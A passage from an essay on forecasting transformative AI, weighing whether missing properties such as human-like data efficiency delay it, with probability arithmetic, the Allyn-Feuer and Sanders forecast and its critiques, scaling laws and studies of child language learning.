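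Byrnes's earlier essay allowed for a longer delay. He thought it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that developers would have reliable industrial systems within ten years of understanding the algorithm. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image contest, to GPT-2, a language model with more than a billion weights. Byrnes guessed that a successor to deep learning would take three to six years, since it could reuse much of the hardware, money and expertise. Even a sudden discovery might therefore come several years before its effects.

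A reader replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that a new method would probably arrive in weaker versions first. Researchers would combine these with language models, run them on enormous clusters, and automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. The reader also doubted that a simple idea is quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers took many years to develop it. The reader estimated that a Go program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computation to get from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best players.

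This dispute affects how much a sceptic can conclude from a lack of visible progress. If the reader is right, early versions of X should attract attention well in advance, so their absence is some evidence that success is not near. If Byrnes is right, the field would look much the same two years before success as twenty years before, so the absence means little, but it would be just as hard to argue that success is near. His own range of 5 to 25 years reflects this. He would not rule out very fast development, since language models went from nonexistence in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, but he could not rule out 2050 either.

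### Automated AI research

AI systems may also do the searching. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) applies this idea to data efficiency. The essay says that today's methods need far too much data to learn every job in the economy, but predicts that AI will first become superhuman at AI research, within a data centre, and then invent a learning algorithm at least as data-efficient as a person's.

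The essay argues that an algorithm developed on virtual tasks could still work in the real world, because a training method can apply more widely than the networks it trains. A network that has learned chess is no good at Go, but AlphaZero's method works for both games. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters on the savannah, and people now use it to do theoretical physics. With an equally general algorithm, AI could learn jobs from an amount of experience that is practical to collect. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of recorded experience.

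The essay acknowledges two problems that would slow this process down. First, AI systems understand today's methods partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use them. No such material will exist for a method that AI has just invented, and a data-inefficient learner cannot master it from a single paper. Second, developers can now improve the quality of data by hiring experts or copying good software, but once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist.

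Forethought's author would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time required, and does not think they would stop progress from accelerating. For example, suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each improvement still takes half as long as the one before.

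The essay is less confident about how the process begins. AI can learn from a great deal of code but has much less data on how to choose a promising research question, and this shortage might significantly delay the automation of AI research. If training on one task continues to transfer poorly to others, developers may have to create data for most parts of a researcher's job. It also acknowledges that some discoveries help only in larger training runs, so a shortage of computing power could very plausibly prevent the acceleration. The lack of suitable data also strengthens the objection that AI may need X to do the research that would supply X.

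Measurements from inside AI companies show how far AI has come without human-level data efficiency. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day of human work. But humans had intervened in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

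OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that by October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. Part of the improvement may be due to researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

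Anthropic measures something slightly different in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. On its scale, AI "leads" a piece of work if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

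These shares do not measure how much faster research is going. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. It reported in November that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (summarized in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). Faster growth in training computation was not the cause. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain (reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The underlying index covers tasks that are easy to check, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

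If the search for X sped up by the same factor, a discovery that would have taken ten years would take a little over five. But the search may speed up less than that. Suppose half of those ten years would go into finding the right idea and half into programming and experiments. If AI makes only the second half ten times faster, the total falls to five and a half years, and it could not fall below five however fast that half became. OpenAI warns more generally that the work AI is worst at will take up more of researchers' time and limit progress.

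People still have their clearest lead over AI in coming up with ideas. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. At OpenAI, the researchers responsible for the main stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of these researchers had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after the agent suggested a change.

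AI is also getting better at deciding what to try next, which is part of the judgment that Forethought's author expected to be hard to learn from existing data. Anthropic tested Claude at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Matching a researcher's next step is much easier than inventing a new kind of learning. But if AI can keep improving at such decisions while still learning inefficiently from data, the claim that it needs data efficiency to do research becomes harder to defend.

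## How the two conditions combine into a probability

In the strong form of the argument, both conditions and the conclusion contain the word "probably". But two claims that are each probably true may still be unlikely to both be true. Simple arithmetic shows how much doubt about early transformative AI the two conditions support.

### A ceiling on the forecast

Pick a date T, such as the end of 2035. Let N mean that transformative AI by that date requires X, and let D mean that AI systems still lack X on that date. If N and D are both true, transformative AI cannot have arrived by T. It can arrive only if at least one of them is false, so

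P(transformative AI by T) ≤ 1 − P(N) × P(D given N)

where P(D given N) is the probability that X is still missing, assuming that it is necessary.

Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that X is necessary and 70% sure that, if it is, machines will still lack it at T. The probability that X blocks transformative AI is then 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, so the probability of transformative AI by T is at most 44%. If both figures are 50%, the probability that X blocks it is only 25%, and the probability of transformative AI by T is at most 75%.

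Kokotajlo asked for reasons to think that each condition is probably true. If "probably" means just over 50%, the maximum probability of early transformative AI is still almost 75%, so the two conditions alone do not make it unlikely. Someone equally confident in both conditions would have to be at least 71% sure of each to lower that maximum to 50%, and about 95% sure of each to lower it to 10%.

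A forecast should be lower than the ceiling, because transformative AI may fail to arrive by T even if X does not stop it. Chips may cost too much, governments may intervene, or AI may lack something else. The sceptic can get the forecast by multiplying the ceiling by the probability that transformative AI arrives by T if X does not block it. If that probability is 50%, a ceiling of 44% gives a forecast of 22%, and a ceiling of 75% gives 37.5%.

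For the same reason, a ceiling can matter even when it is higher than the original forecast. If a forecaster arrived at 40% by considering only size and training, and not whether X might be an obstacle, a ceiling of 75% should lower the forecast to 30%.

A sceptic who says that X will probably still be missing in 2035 may be forgetting the words "given N" and picturing today's modest efforts to find it. But if X is necessary, its absence will delay progress, and researchers will search harder for it, as Karnofsky argued. That might reduce the 70% to 50%, which would raise the ceiling from 44% to 60%. The adjustment can also go the other way, since AI may need X to do the research that would find it.

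The ceiling also depends on the date. If P(N) stays at 80% while the probability that X is missing falls from 90% in 2028 to 70% in 2032 and 30% in 2040, the ceiling rises from 28% to 44% and then to 76%. P(N) may fall too, because cheaper computing makes it easier to build transformative AI without X.

### Several missing properties at once

Sceptics often name more than one property. Suppose there are five, and each on its own would give a ceiling of 75%. If they are independent, the probability that none of them blocks transformative AI is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. But if either all five block it or none does, the joint ceiling is still 75%.

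The joint ceiling can also be lower than 24%. Suppose a sceptic is certain that exactly one of four properties will block transformative AI but has no idea which. Each property has a 25% chance of being the obstacle and would give a ceiling of 75% by itself, but the joint ceiling is zero. A person can therefore have good reason to expect a delay without being confident about any particular X. But the sceptic then needs evidence that something on the list will be an obstacle, which is different from evidence about each item.

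The properties should not be treated as independent, mainly because one breakthrough could supply several of them. The learning algorithm that Byrnes expects, for example, would learn from little data and keep learning for as long as it runs. Learning from little data also makes it easier to learn on the job. A system that needs only three examples of a procedure can pick it up during a day at work, whereas one that needs 30,000 may never see that many in a single job.

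Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone finds an algorithm by T that supplies all five properties. If nobody does, each property separately has a 50% chance of being an obstacle. Each on its own still gives a ceiling of 75%, but the joint ceiling is now

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 52%

which is more than twice the figure for five independent properties.

### A forecast with ten requirements

The best-known forecast of this kind covers much more than properties of the brain. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The paper multiplies the probabilities of ten events that they considered necessary.

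| Requirement by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Somebody invents a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running the equivalent of one person costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots on a large scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
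| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Each probability is conditional on the events above it in the table having happened. The first five multiply to about 1.1%, and the other five reduce this to 0.4%.

The first two rows are close to an argument from property X. Together they leave a 24% chance that AI will have suitable algorithms and be able to learn quickly enough. The third row lowers the total more, and it also depends on a comparison with the brain. Sanders said in an online discussion that they had guessed the brain does the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. He said he could easily be persuaded to lower this by a factor of ten or more, and that lowering it by a factor of 10 to 100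 would raise the third row's probability from 16% by 10 to 20 percentage points. Even at 36%, the final probability would be only 0.9%.

The two men estimate the probability of AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than people cost. Sanders said they would have given higher odds for AI as smart as people, or for AI that more than doubled the world's economic output. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI is also less demanding, since an AI scientist could meet it without a robot body, so the two men's estimate is not a forecast of transformative AI in his sense.

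It also applies to one date. The same method gave 41% for 2100, and Sanders guessed 3% for 2053 "without much thought".

### The objection to multiplying many stages

Critics called the estimate an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy", which Yudkowsky had described in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a 2016 post about the election forecaster Nate Silver. Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and given each a 50% chance, which multiplies to less than 2%. After Trump had passed four, the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets put his chances at 74%.

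Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages by how they looked at the start. Silver should have imagined a race in which Trump had already done well, since whatever carried Trump through the early stages would probably help him in the later ones. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who have learned to avoid overconfidence are especially prone to this mistake. The market's figure implied something like an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then survive the convention. Many careful people would hesitate to give probabilities that high. But a forecaster who never goes above 80% for any stage can't give a ten-stage event more than an 11% chance, or a twenty-stage event more than about 1%.

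Yudkowsky had also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. In a reply added to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Kaufman said that his probabilities already assumed that the earlier stages had succeeded, and that he had left out other routes because one was far more likely than the rest. In a separate post, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he asked for more examples before anyone concluded that the method usually gives bad estimates. That request was reasonable, since Trump's nomination is one case and nobody yet knows whether cryonics will work.

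Optimists can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to success and slightly overestimating the chance that each works. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one works, while raising each to 10% gives 65%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They acknowledged that almost any ten probabilities will have a small product, and that their framework would be unfair if it ignored other routes or estimated each stage without assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded. They said they had avoided the first mistake by keeping the stages general, except for assuming that the AI would almost certainly run on semiconductor chips from expensive factories. They said they had avoided the second by imagining a world already on its way to such AI, where they expected chip factories to be built much faster than today but the risk of war to be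 higher. They advised readers who thought that one stage guaranteed another to set the second stage's probability to 100%.

Following that advice shows how much correlation alone can explain. If good algorithms and low running costs guaranteed fast learning, good robots and enough chips, those three rows would be 100% and the total would rise ninefold, from 0.4% to 3.6%. It would still be low, mostly because low running costs have only a 16% probability. If that were 50%, the total would be about 11%.

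Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the more basic criticism that a war or a shortage of chips makes AI harder to build but not impossible, so a forecaster should add up the difficulties instead of multiplying the chances of avoiding each one. If five independent quantities are each equally likely to be above or below average, all five are above average only one time in 32, but their sum is above average half the time, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. Similarly, if chips cost ten times as much as expected but better algorithms need a tenth of the computation, the AI costs the same to run.

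Sanders answered that their probabilities were conditional, and that the last five rows covered only events severe enough to delay the AI past 2043. Christiano replied, correctly, that conditional probabilities do not solve the problem. Multiplying them gives the probability that all ten events happen, which equals the probability of the AI only if it needs all ten. The dispute is therefore still about the first condition. Christiano withdrew part of his criticism when he saw that the 16% already allowed for algorithms much better than the brain's, but this left him unsure what the first two rows were supposed to measure.

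He also thought they had used the same evidence several times. They cited the slow progress of self-driving cars as a sign that AI might learn slowly, but they also thought AI lacked good enough algorithms and computing power, and either of those could explain the slow progress by itself. A sceptic with a list of missing properties can easily do the same. If AI fails to run a company for a year, that is some evidence that it lacks at least one necessary property. It is weaker evidence that AI lacks any particular one of five properties, because evidence that one caused the failure weakens the case for the other four.

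News about AI can also change several of these probabilities at once. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how forecasts that AGI would arrive soon became popular after the first "reasoning" models appeared in late 2024, became less popular during 2025, and returned in early 2026, when many experts suddenly expected AI to start improving itself very quickly. Anyone who became more hopeful about algorithms in early 2026 probably had reason to be more hopeful about costs and robots too.

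Other critics focused on events that would speed AI up. One reader pointed out that the table includes five events that could delay progress but none that could speed it up again. The reader suggested an international race, an economic boom that pours money into AI, and an expensive AI that makes scientific breakthroughs. If each had a 5% chance of putting a late project back on schedule, the total would rise to about 14%. Even a 1% chance for each would give about 3%. Sanders agreed that the table did not give such events their own probabilities and that adding them was reasonable.

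The most important alternative route was automated AI research. Christiano expected AI to transform the world while it was still much worse than people at learning quickly, so he did not think the second row was necessary. He and Sanders agreed that their biggest disagreement was over how fast AI would improve itself. Sanders thought that automating half the work at OpenAI, which then had about 400 employees, would be like having 800 employees and would not change much, because the company would still need computing power for its experiments. METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic is some evidence for Christiano's view, but it does not show how much further progress will accelerate.

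### How the description of X moves both numbers

Both probabilities depend on how broadly a sceptic describes X. The invented figures below show how this affects the ceiling when X is some form of lasting memory.

| Description of X | P(N) | P(D given N) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing new knowledge in the weights during use | 30% | 80% | 76% |
| Keeping what it learns on a long job, by any means | 90% | 30% | 73% |

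The ceilings are nearly the same because the narrow description's lower probability in the first column roughly offsets its higher probability in the second. A sceptic who combines the 90% from one row with the 80% from the other gets a ceiling of 28%, which neither description supports.

If the sceptic broadens the description of X further, to "whatever transformative AI turns out to need", P(N) is 100%, and the ceiling is the probability that AI will have everything it needs by T. To estimate that probability, the sceptic must already have a forecast for transformative AI, so the argument adds nothing to the forecast.

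## Data efficiency

Kokotajlo used data efficiency to show how a bad argument from property X could become a good one. The bad version is that a person who learned as inefficiently as AI would count as severely disabled, so transformative AI is not near. He replied that a bird as energy-inefficient as an aeroplane would be disabled too, yet aeroplanes work fine. The good version, inspired by an argument of Ajeya Cotra's, addresses both conditions. There is now evidence on several of the claims he had not checked in 2021.

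### How large the gap looks

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gave a newer version of the argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. Developers train leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are short pieces of text. A training set of 10 to 100 trillion tokens is 50,000 to 500,000 times the person's total.

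Patel also compares how people and machines learn to drive. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Even if the 16 years before that count as training, he thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. A rough calculation supports his estimate for Tesla. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven some 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which at 30 miles an hour is about 330 million hours, or 3,500 times as many. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are only about 70 times as many hours, but Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. These ratios compare the experience available rather than the experience used, because neither company learns equally from every mile.

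Patel puts more weight on the training a model needs after it has read its trillions of tokens. To add a skill such as polishing a Word document or drafting a securities filing, developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. The model may then attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel points out that an educated person does not need 100 professors to learn another programming language.

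### What a larger network would save

Larger networks learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any of them. Patel puts leading models at about 5 trillion weights and the brain at 100 trillion synapses. Perhaps, then, AI only has to grow. He answers with a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of weights and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, because text is partly unpredictable. The size term, A/N^a, is the extra error from having too few weights, and the data term, B/D^b, is the extra error from training on too little text.

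Suppose a developer has divided a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to N × D, between weights and text in the best way. Adding 1% to N and taking 1% from D must then leave the error unchanged. The first change shrinks the size term by about a% of itself, and the second enlarges the data term by about b% of itself. The two effects cancel only if

a × size term = b × data term

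so the size term is b/a times the data term.

Now let the network become infinitely large. The size term vanishes, and the data term can grow to 1 + b/a times its old value before the error is back where it started. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^b, the amount of text can shrink by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study of language models found a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values the factor is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. A brain-sized network, with 20 times as many weights as today's, would cut the data needed by a factor of about 4.5. Both factors are far below 50,000, and Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

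He says that other constants would not change the nature of the result. That is true of the values researchers have measured. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the same formula to models with 14 million to 600 million weights and got a = 0.283 and b = 0.435, which again gives about 8.5. It isn't true of all possible values, because exponents of 0.1 would give a factor of 1,024.

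The choice of starting model matters more. The calculation begins with a model that makes the best use of its training computation, but *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers rarely release such models. They prefer smaller ones trained on more text, which are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that current practice reaches 2,000 tokens per weight, about 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. From that starting point, the formula implies that a model of unlimited size would need about 140 times less text. Some of the gap in Patel's comparison therefore exists because developers chose to train smaller models on more text.

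The formula also describes only training in which a network sees each token once. Kim and colleagues showed that it can fail badly when tokens are repeated. They trained networks repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, about Patel's figure for a young adult. With standard settings, a network of 1.4 billion weights did worse than one of 600 million, because it had begun to memorize the text. Stronger weight decay, which discourages memorizing by pulling the weights towards zero, made larger networks better again. The exponent for size was then 1.02 instead of 0.34, so the error fell much faster towards its floor as the networks grew. A different training recipe also lowered the floor itself, which even the infinitely large network in Patel's calculation cannot do.

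Placing people on such a curve is also a problem. Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, observes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do. If people are poor at the task that L measures, we can't use the curve to work out how much text a machine would need to match them at their jobs. Patel's derivation is still good evidence that developers cannot get human data efficiency just by enlarging today's models.

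### How much of the gap is real

A model trained on 10 trillion tokens can answer questions on far more subjects than any person can. It can discuss medieval law and write software in dozens of languages, and much of its training text went into that breadth. A ratio of 50,000 therefore partly reflects how much more the model learned. Nobody knows how much text a model would need to learn only what one person knows, but it would presumably be less.

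People also bring earlier learning to each new task. Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a simple platform game. In the normal version, players could see immediately that a ladder was for climbing and that spikes were dangerous. In altered versions, the researchers replaced recognizable objects with plain blocks, disguised which surfaces would hold the character, or turned gravity sideways. When they hid the main clues about objects all at once, the average time to finish rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorizing moves. Most of the changes hardly affected a learning program that the researchers tested on a related game, because it had no prior knowledge of the objects.

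Much of what looks like fast learning is thus knowledge that players already had. But the experiment cannot show how they got it or how quickly a machine could. Even in the hardest version, players understood that objects persist and that actions have effects.

Steven Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving lessons with all the data Waymo has collected. As a fairer test, he proposes giving a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in a car. He says that no existing program would then drive like a person, because anyone who had such a program would have used it instead of doing what Waymo and Tesla did.

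One possible reply is that the network has to be small enough to run on the car's computer. Tesla's widely installed Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each, which is roughly one three-thousandth of the number of synapses in the brain. A smaller network needs more data to perform as well. Byrnes doubts that size explains the failure. His test is the right one, since it gives both learners the same experience, but the companies' behaviour is weak evidence of its result. They need software that runs in a car, so they have had little reason to try a network that needs a data centre.

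**Sensory input.** Comparisons that count only words leave out what a child sees. On one estimate, extrapolated from guinea pigs, a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, a child receives some 300 trillion bytes by the age of 12, nearly four times as much data as a training set of 40 trillion tokens.

Gwern finds this unconvincing because most of the signal is repetition. Someone sitting at a computer screen receives millions of bits a second and learns very little from them. Blind people provide better evidence. Byrnes estimates, without having checked the figure, that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. If so, a child blind from birth receives only about 3 trillion bytes by age 12, less than a twentieth of the machine's text, yet grows up as intelligent as other children. He adds that the same is true of people who are both deaf and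 blind, except on tasks that depend directly on the missing senses. The quantity of sensory data therefore cannot be what makes people intelligent, though some experience of objects and other people may still be essential, and touch provides much of it.

Patel similarly argues that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is less persuasive because signs are words too. A deaf child with fluent signing parents gets full exposure to language, and deaf children who get no accessible language early in life often have lasting trouble with language.

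The trillions of tokens used to train a language model may only make up for what evolution had already built into the brain. Patel replies that the genome is far too small to hold the weights of a trained network, since it contains less than a gigabyte of information and a leading model takes up terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied a good learning method, a useful initial layout and a tendency to pay attention to the right things. That would explain why people need less data than models do, but the gap would remain, and developers would still have to find something equivalent.

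Brains replay past experience, and machines can too. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system from 2024, builds a model of each game and uses it to plan and to learn more from past moves. With about two hours of play per game and no prior knowledge, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of 26 Atari games. It failed badly in games where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. In *Private Eye*, it scored about 100 points, compared with 70,000 for a person.

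Whether such rehearsal should count as data depends on the question. It clearly helps a developer who has plenty of computing power and few examples, but Byrnes objects to leaving it out of comparisons with people. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself, and he would still care about that number even if the program had rehearsed all but 100 of them internally. A person replaying a chess game or an embarrassing memory isn't taking in anything new, so the rehearsal uses up some of the same lifetime. Sleep may be an exception, but even if people replayed each day's events ten times every night, this would explain only a factor of ten.

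In one experiment Gwern cites, researchers raised chicks in a virtual environment and trained artificial networks on the same views, and the networks learned to recognize objects about as well as the chicks did. The gap also narrows when a trained model meets something new. Gwern cites another experiment in which language models learned to translate an obscure language from a grammar book, and a leading model can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once. This is in-context learning, so the weights do not change, but it weakens Patel's remark about the 100 professors. Trained models learn some new things from very little data and others only from a great deal, and nobody has a good account of which things will need more.

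### Children and models with the same amount of text

The cleanest comparisons use models trained on roughly as many words as a child hears. Estimates of that number range from about 6 million to 60 million by age five.

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tests four points of English grammar that linguists have often thought children could not learn from what they hear. One is how to form questions. To turn "The man who is tall will leave" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front, even though "is" comes first. Examples that would teach this rule directly make up less than 0.1% of the speech children hear, yet children follow it by about age four or five.

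The researchers trained small transformers on 10, 30, 50 and 100 million words of mostly transcribed speech and simple stories. In all but the largest set, they removed the sentences that showed the rules directly. They then counted how often the models assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Guessing would score 50%.

| Point of grammar | 10 million words | 100 million words |
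|---|---|---|
| Limits on where a question word can come from ("islands") | 68% | 82% |
| Forming yes/no questions | 56% | 52% |
| What "himself" and "herself" can refer to | 53% | 73% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 78% | 92% |

Even with 10 million words, the models scored above chance on all four points of grammar, which is evidence against the claim that only a learner with inborn grammar could make any progress. But they improved more slowly than children do, and did not improve at all on questions. Yang and colleagues also tried building in three biases inspired by human learning, such as paying more attention to recent words early in training. These improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the four points. The tests for children and models differ too much for an exact comparison of scores.

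Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, looked at how the speed of learning changes. He analysed repeated vocabulary checklists that the parents of 1,841 children had filled in between the ages of 8 and 36 months. Three of the five groups spoke American English, one Norwegian and one Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word grow in proportion to

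age^κ

If κ is 1, every hour of listening counts equally, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates of κ for the five groups ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and the models' κ stayed close to 1. Each further increase in text removed the same proportion of the remaining error, whereas children learned more and more efficiently from what they heard.

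This is the most specific evidence for a missing property, because it describes how human learning differs, not just that it needs less data. But besides gaining experience, children between one and three develop better memories, process speech faster, and get better at pronouncing words they already understand. Frank acknowledges that his evidence rests on statistical fit and parents' reports. His models were also small, and in-context learning becomes strong only in models trained on far more text.

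*Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) tested language models trained on text from recordings made in the homes of 20 English-speaking families. Each family supplied between 1,000 and 725,000 tokens, for a total of 2.8 million. A GPT-2 model trained on all of the text chose the grammatical sentence 67% of the time, compared with an average of 55% for models trained on single families. Its judgments of which words have similar meanings correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.15. On a test of basic knowledge about the world, it scored 50%, no better than guessing.

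Models trained on artificial dialogues that GPT-4 wrote to cover more varied situations improved faster on most of the tests. People talking at home leave out what everyone in the room can see, so transcripts alone are a poor source of facts about the world. That part of the gap comes as much from this missing context as from the learning method.

The choice of training text can also matter a great deal. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, found nine kinds of sentence on which a small model trained on 100 million tokens did worse than chance. When they replaced 1% of the training text with passages that included examples of one kind, the model's score on that kind rose in eight of the nine cases. For one kind, which involved words like "himself", the score rose from 37% to 79%. Llama-3 70B, a much larger model trained on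 more than 15 trillion tokens, scored 50%. About 30 examples were enough to bring the small model to 72%.

A model that learns a rule from 30 examples does not always need a lot of data. But the result also fits Patel's view, because the researchers had to find each weakness and write text to correct it, whereas children learn without anyone doing this for them.

### Whether transformative AI needs it

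Inefficient learning is expensive, but a developer pays for it only once, as Patel himself stresses. A person who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would never earn back the cost of the training, but an AI system can do that reading and then use the skill in billions of sessions.

How often a task comes up therefore matters:

uses needed to break even = cost of teaching the skill ÷ saving per use

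If teaching an AI a skill costs $50 million and each use saves $10, the training pays for itself after 5 million uses. Accountants and programmers do many tasks far more often than that. If AI became ten times as data-efficient and the cost fell in proportion, 500,000 uses would be enough. Better data efficiency would therefore make rarer tasks worth automating, but common tasks would be worth automating even without it.

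Some rare tasks are valuable enough to justify almost any training cost. A company might pay millions for a better chip design, for instance. These tasks are hard to automate because there are few examples to train on, and money can't always buy more. Kokotajlo's list of transformative work includes several such tasks, like leading an army, where the situation keeps changing and mistakes do serious damage.

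Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that for most jobs the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself. Programming is an exception because the code is the work. He suggests that training a model to negotiate by having it read about negotiations is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. He doubts that simulations can fill the gap, since a simulator cannot predict what real customers will want. He adds that even existing tests can mislead, noting that the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that an automatic grader had accepted.

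If Reed is right, data efficiency is the wrong property to worry about, because learning more from each example is useless when there are no examples. AI would have to do the work to get them. But data efficiency would affect how much of that work it needed to do. An efficient learner could become useful after a few months in a company, whereas an inefficient one might need more practice than all the companies in its industry could offer. Reed's argument therefore makes data efficiency less valuable inside a closed data centre but more valuable once AI is at work in the economy.

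A model can sometimes learn a task despite a shortage of finished examples. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming, the model can make many attempts and train on the ones that succeed, as long as some do. The same is true of experiments that a computer can run quickly. These tasks matter most for automated AI research, which is why Cotra stopped treating efficient learning as a requirement for the first transformative models.

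The argument that AI needs the brain's data efficiency is therefore strongest for work that is rare, changes quickly and takes months to judge. A sceptic also has to show that AI cannot be transformative without doing such work itself. That is plausible if being transformative means replacing people in most jobs, but harder to defend if AI can transform the economy through common tasks, or by speeding up research until somebody finds a better learning method. Patel leaves that last possibility for a later essay, though he expects demand for human software engineers to be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

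### Whether the gap will close soon

Patel suspects that AI has made little progress in data efficiency over the past few years. One of his reasons is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can copy good training data by querying a public model but can't copy secret training methods that way, so he infers that data has driven most of the progress. The short gap is some evidence for this, but methods also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs.

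The poor record on improving data efficiency is less discouraging if few researchers were trying. The machine-learning researcher Albert Gu, in *More learning, less data*, says that the field has known about the gap for some time and ignored it because scaling worked so well. Researchers now have more reason to close it. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used to train language models grows fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by 3%.

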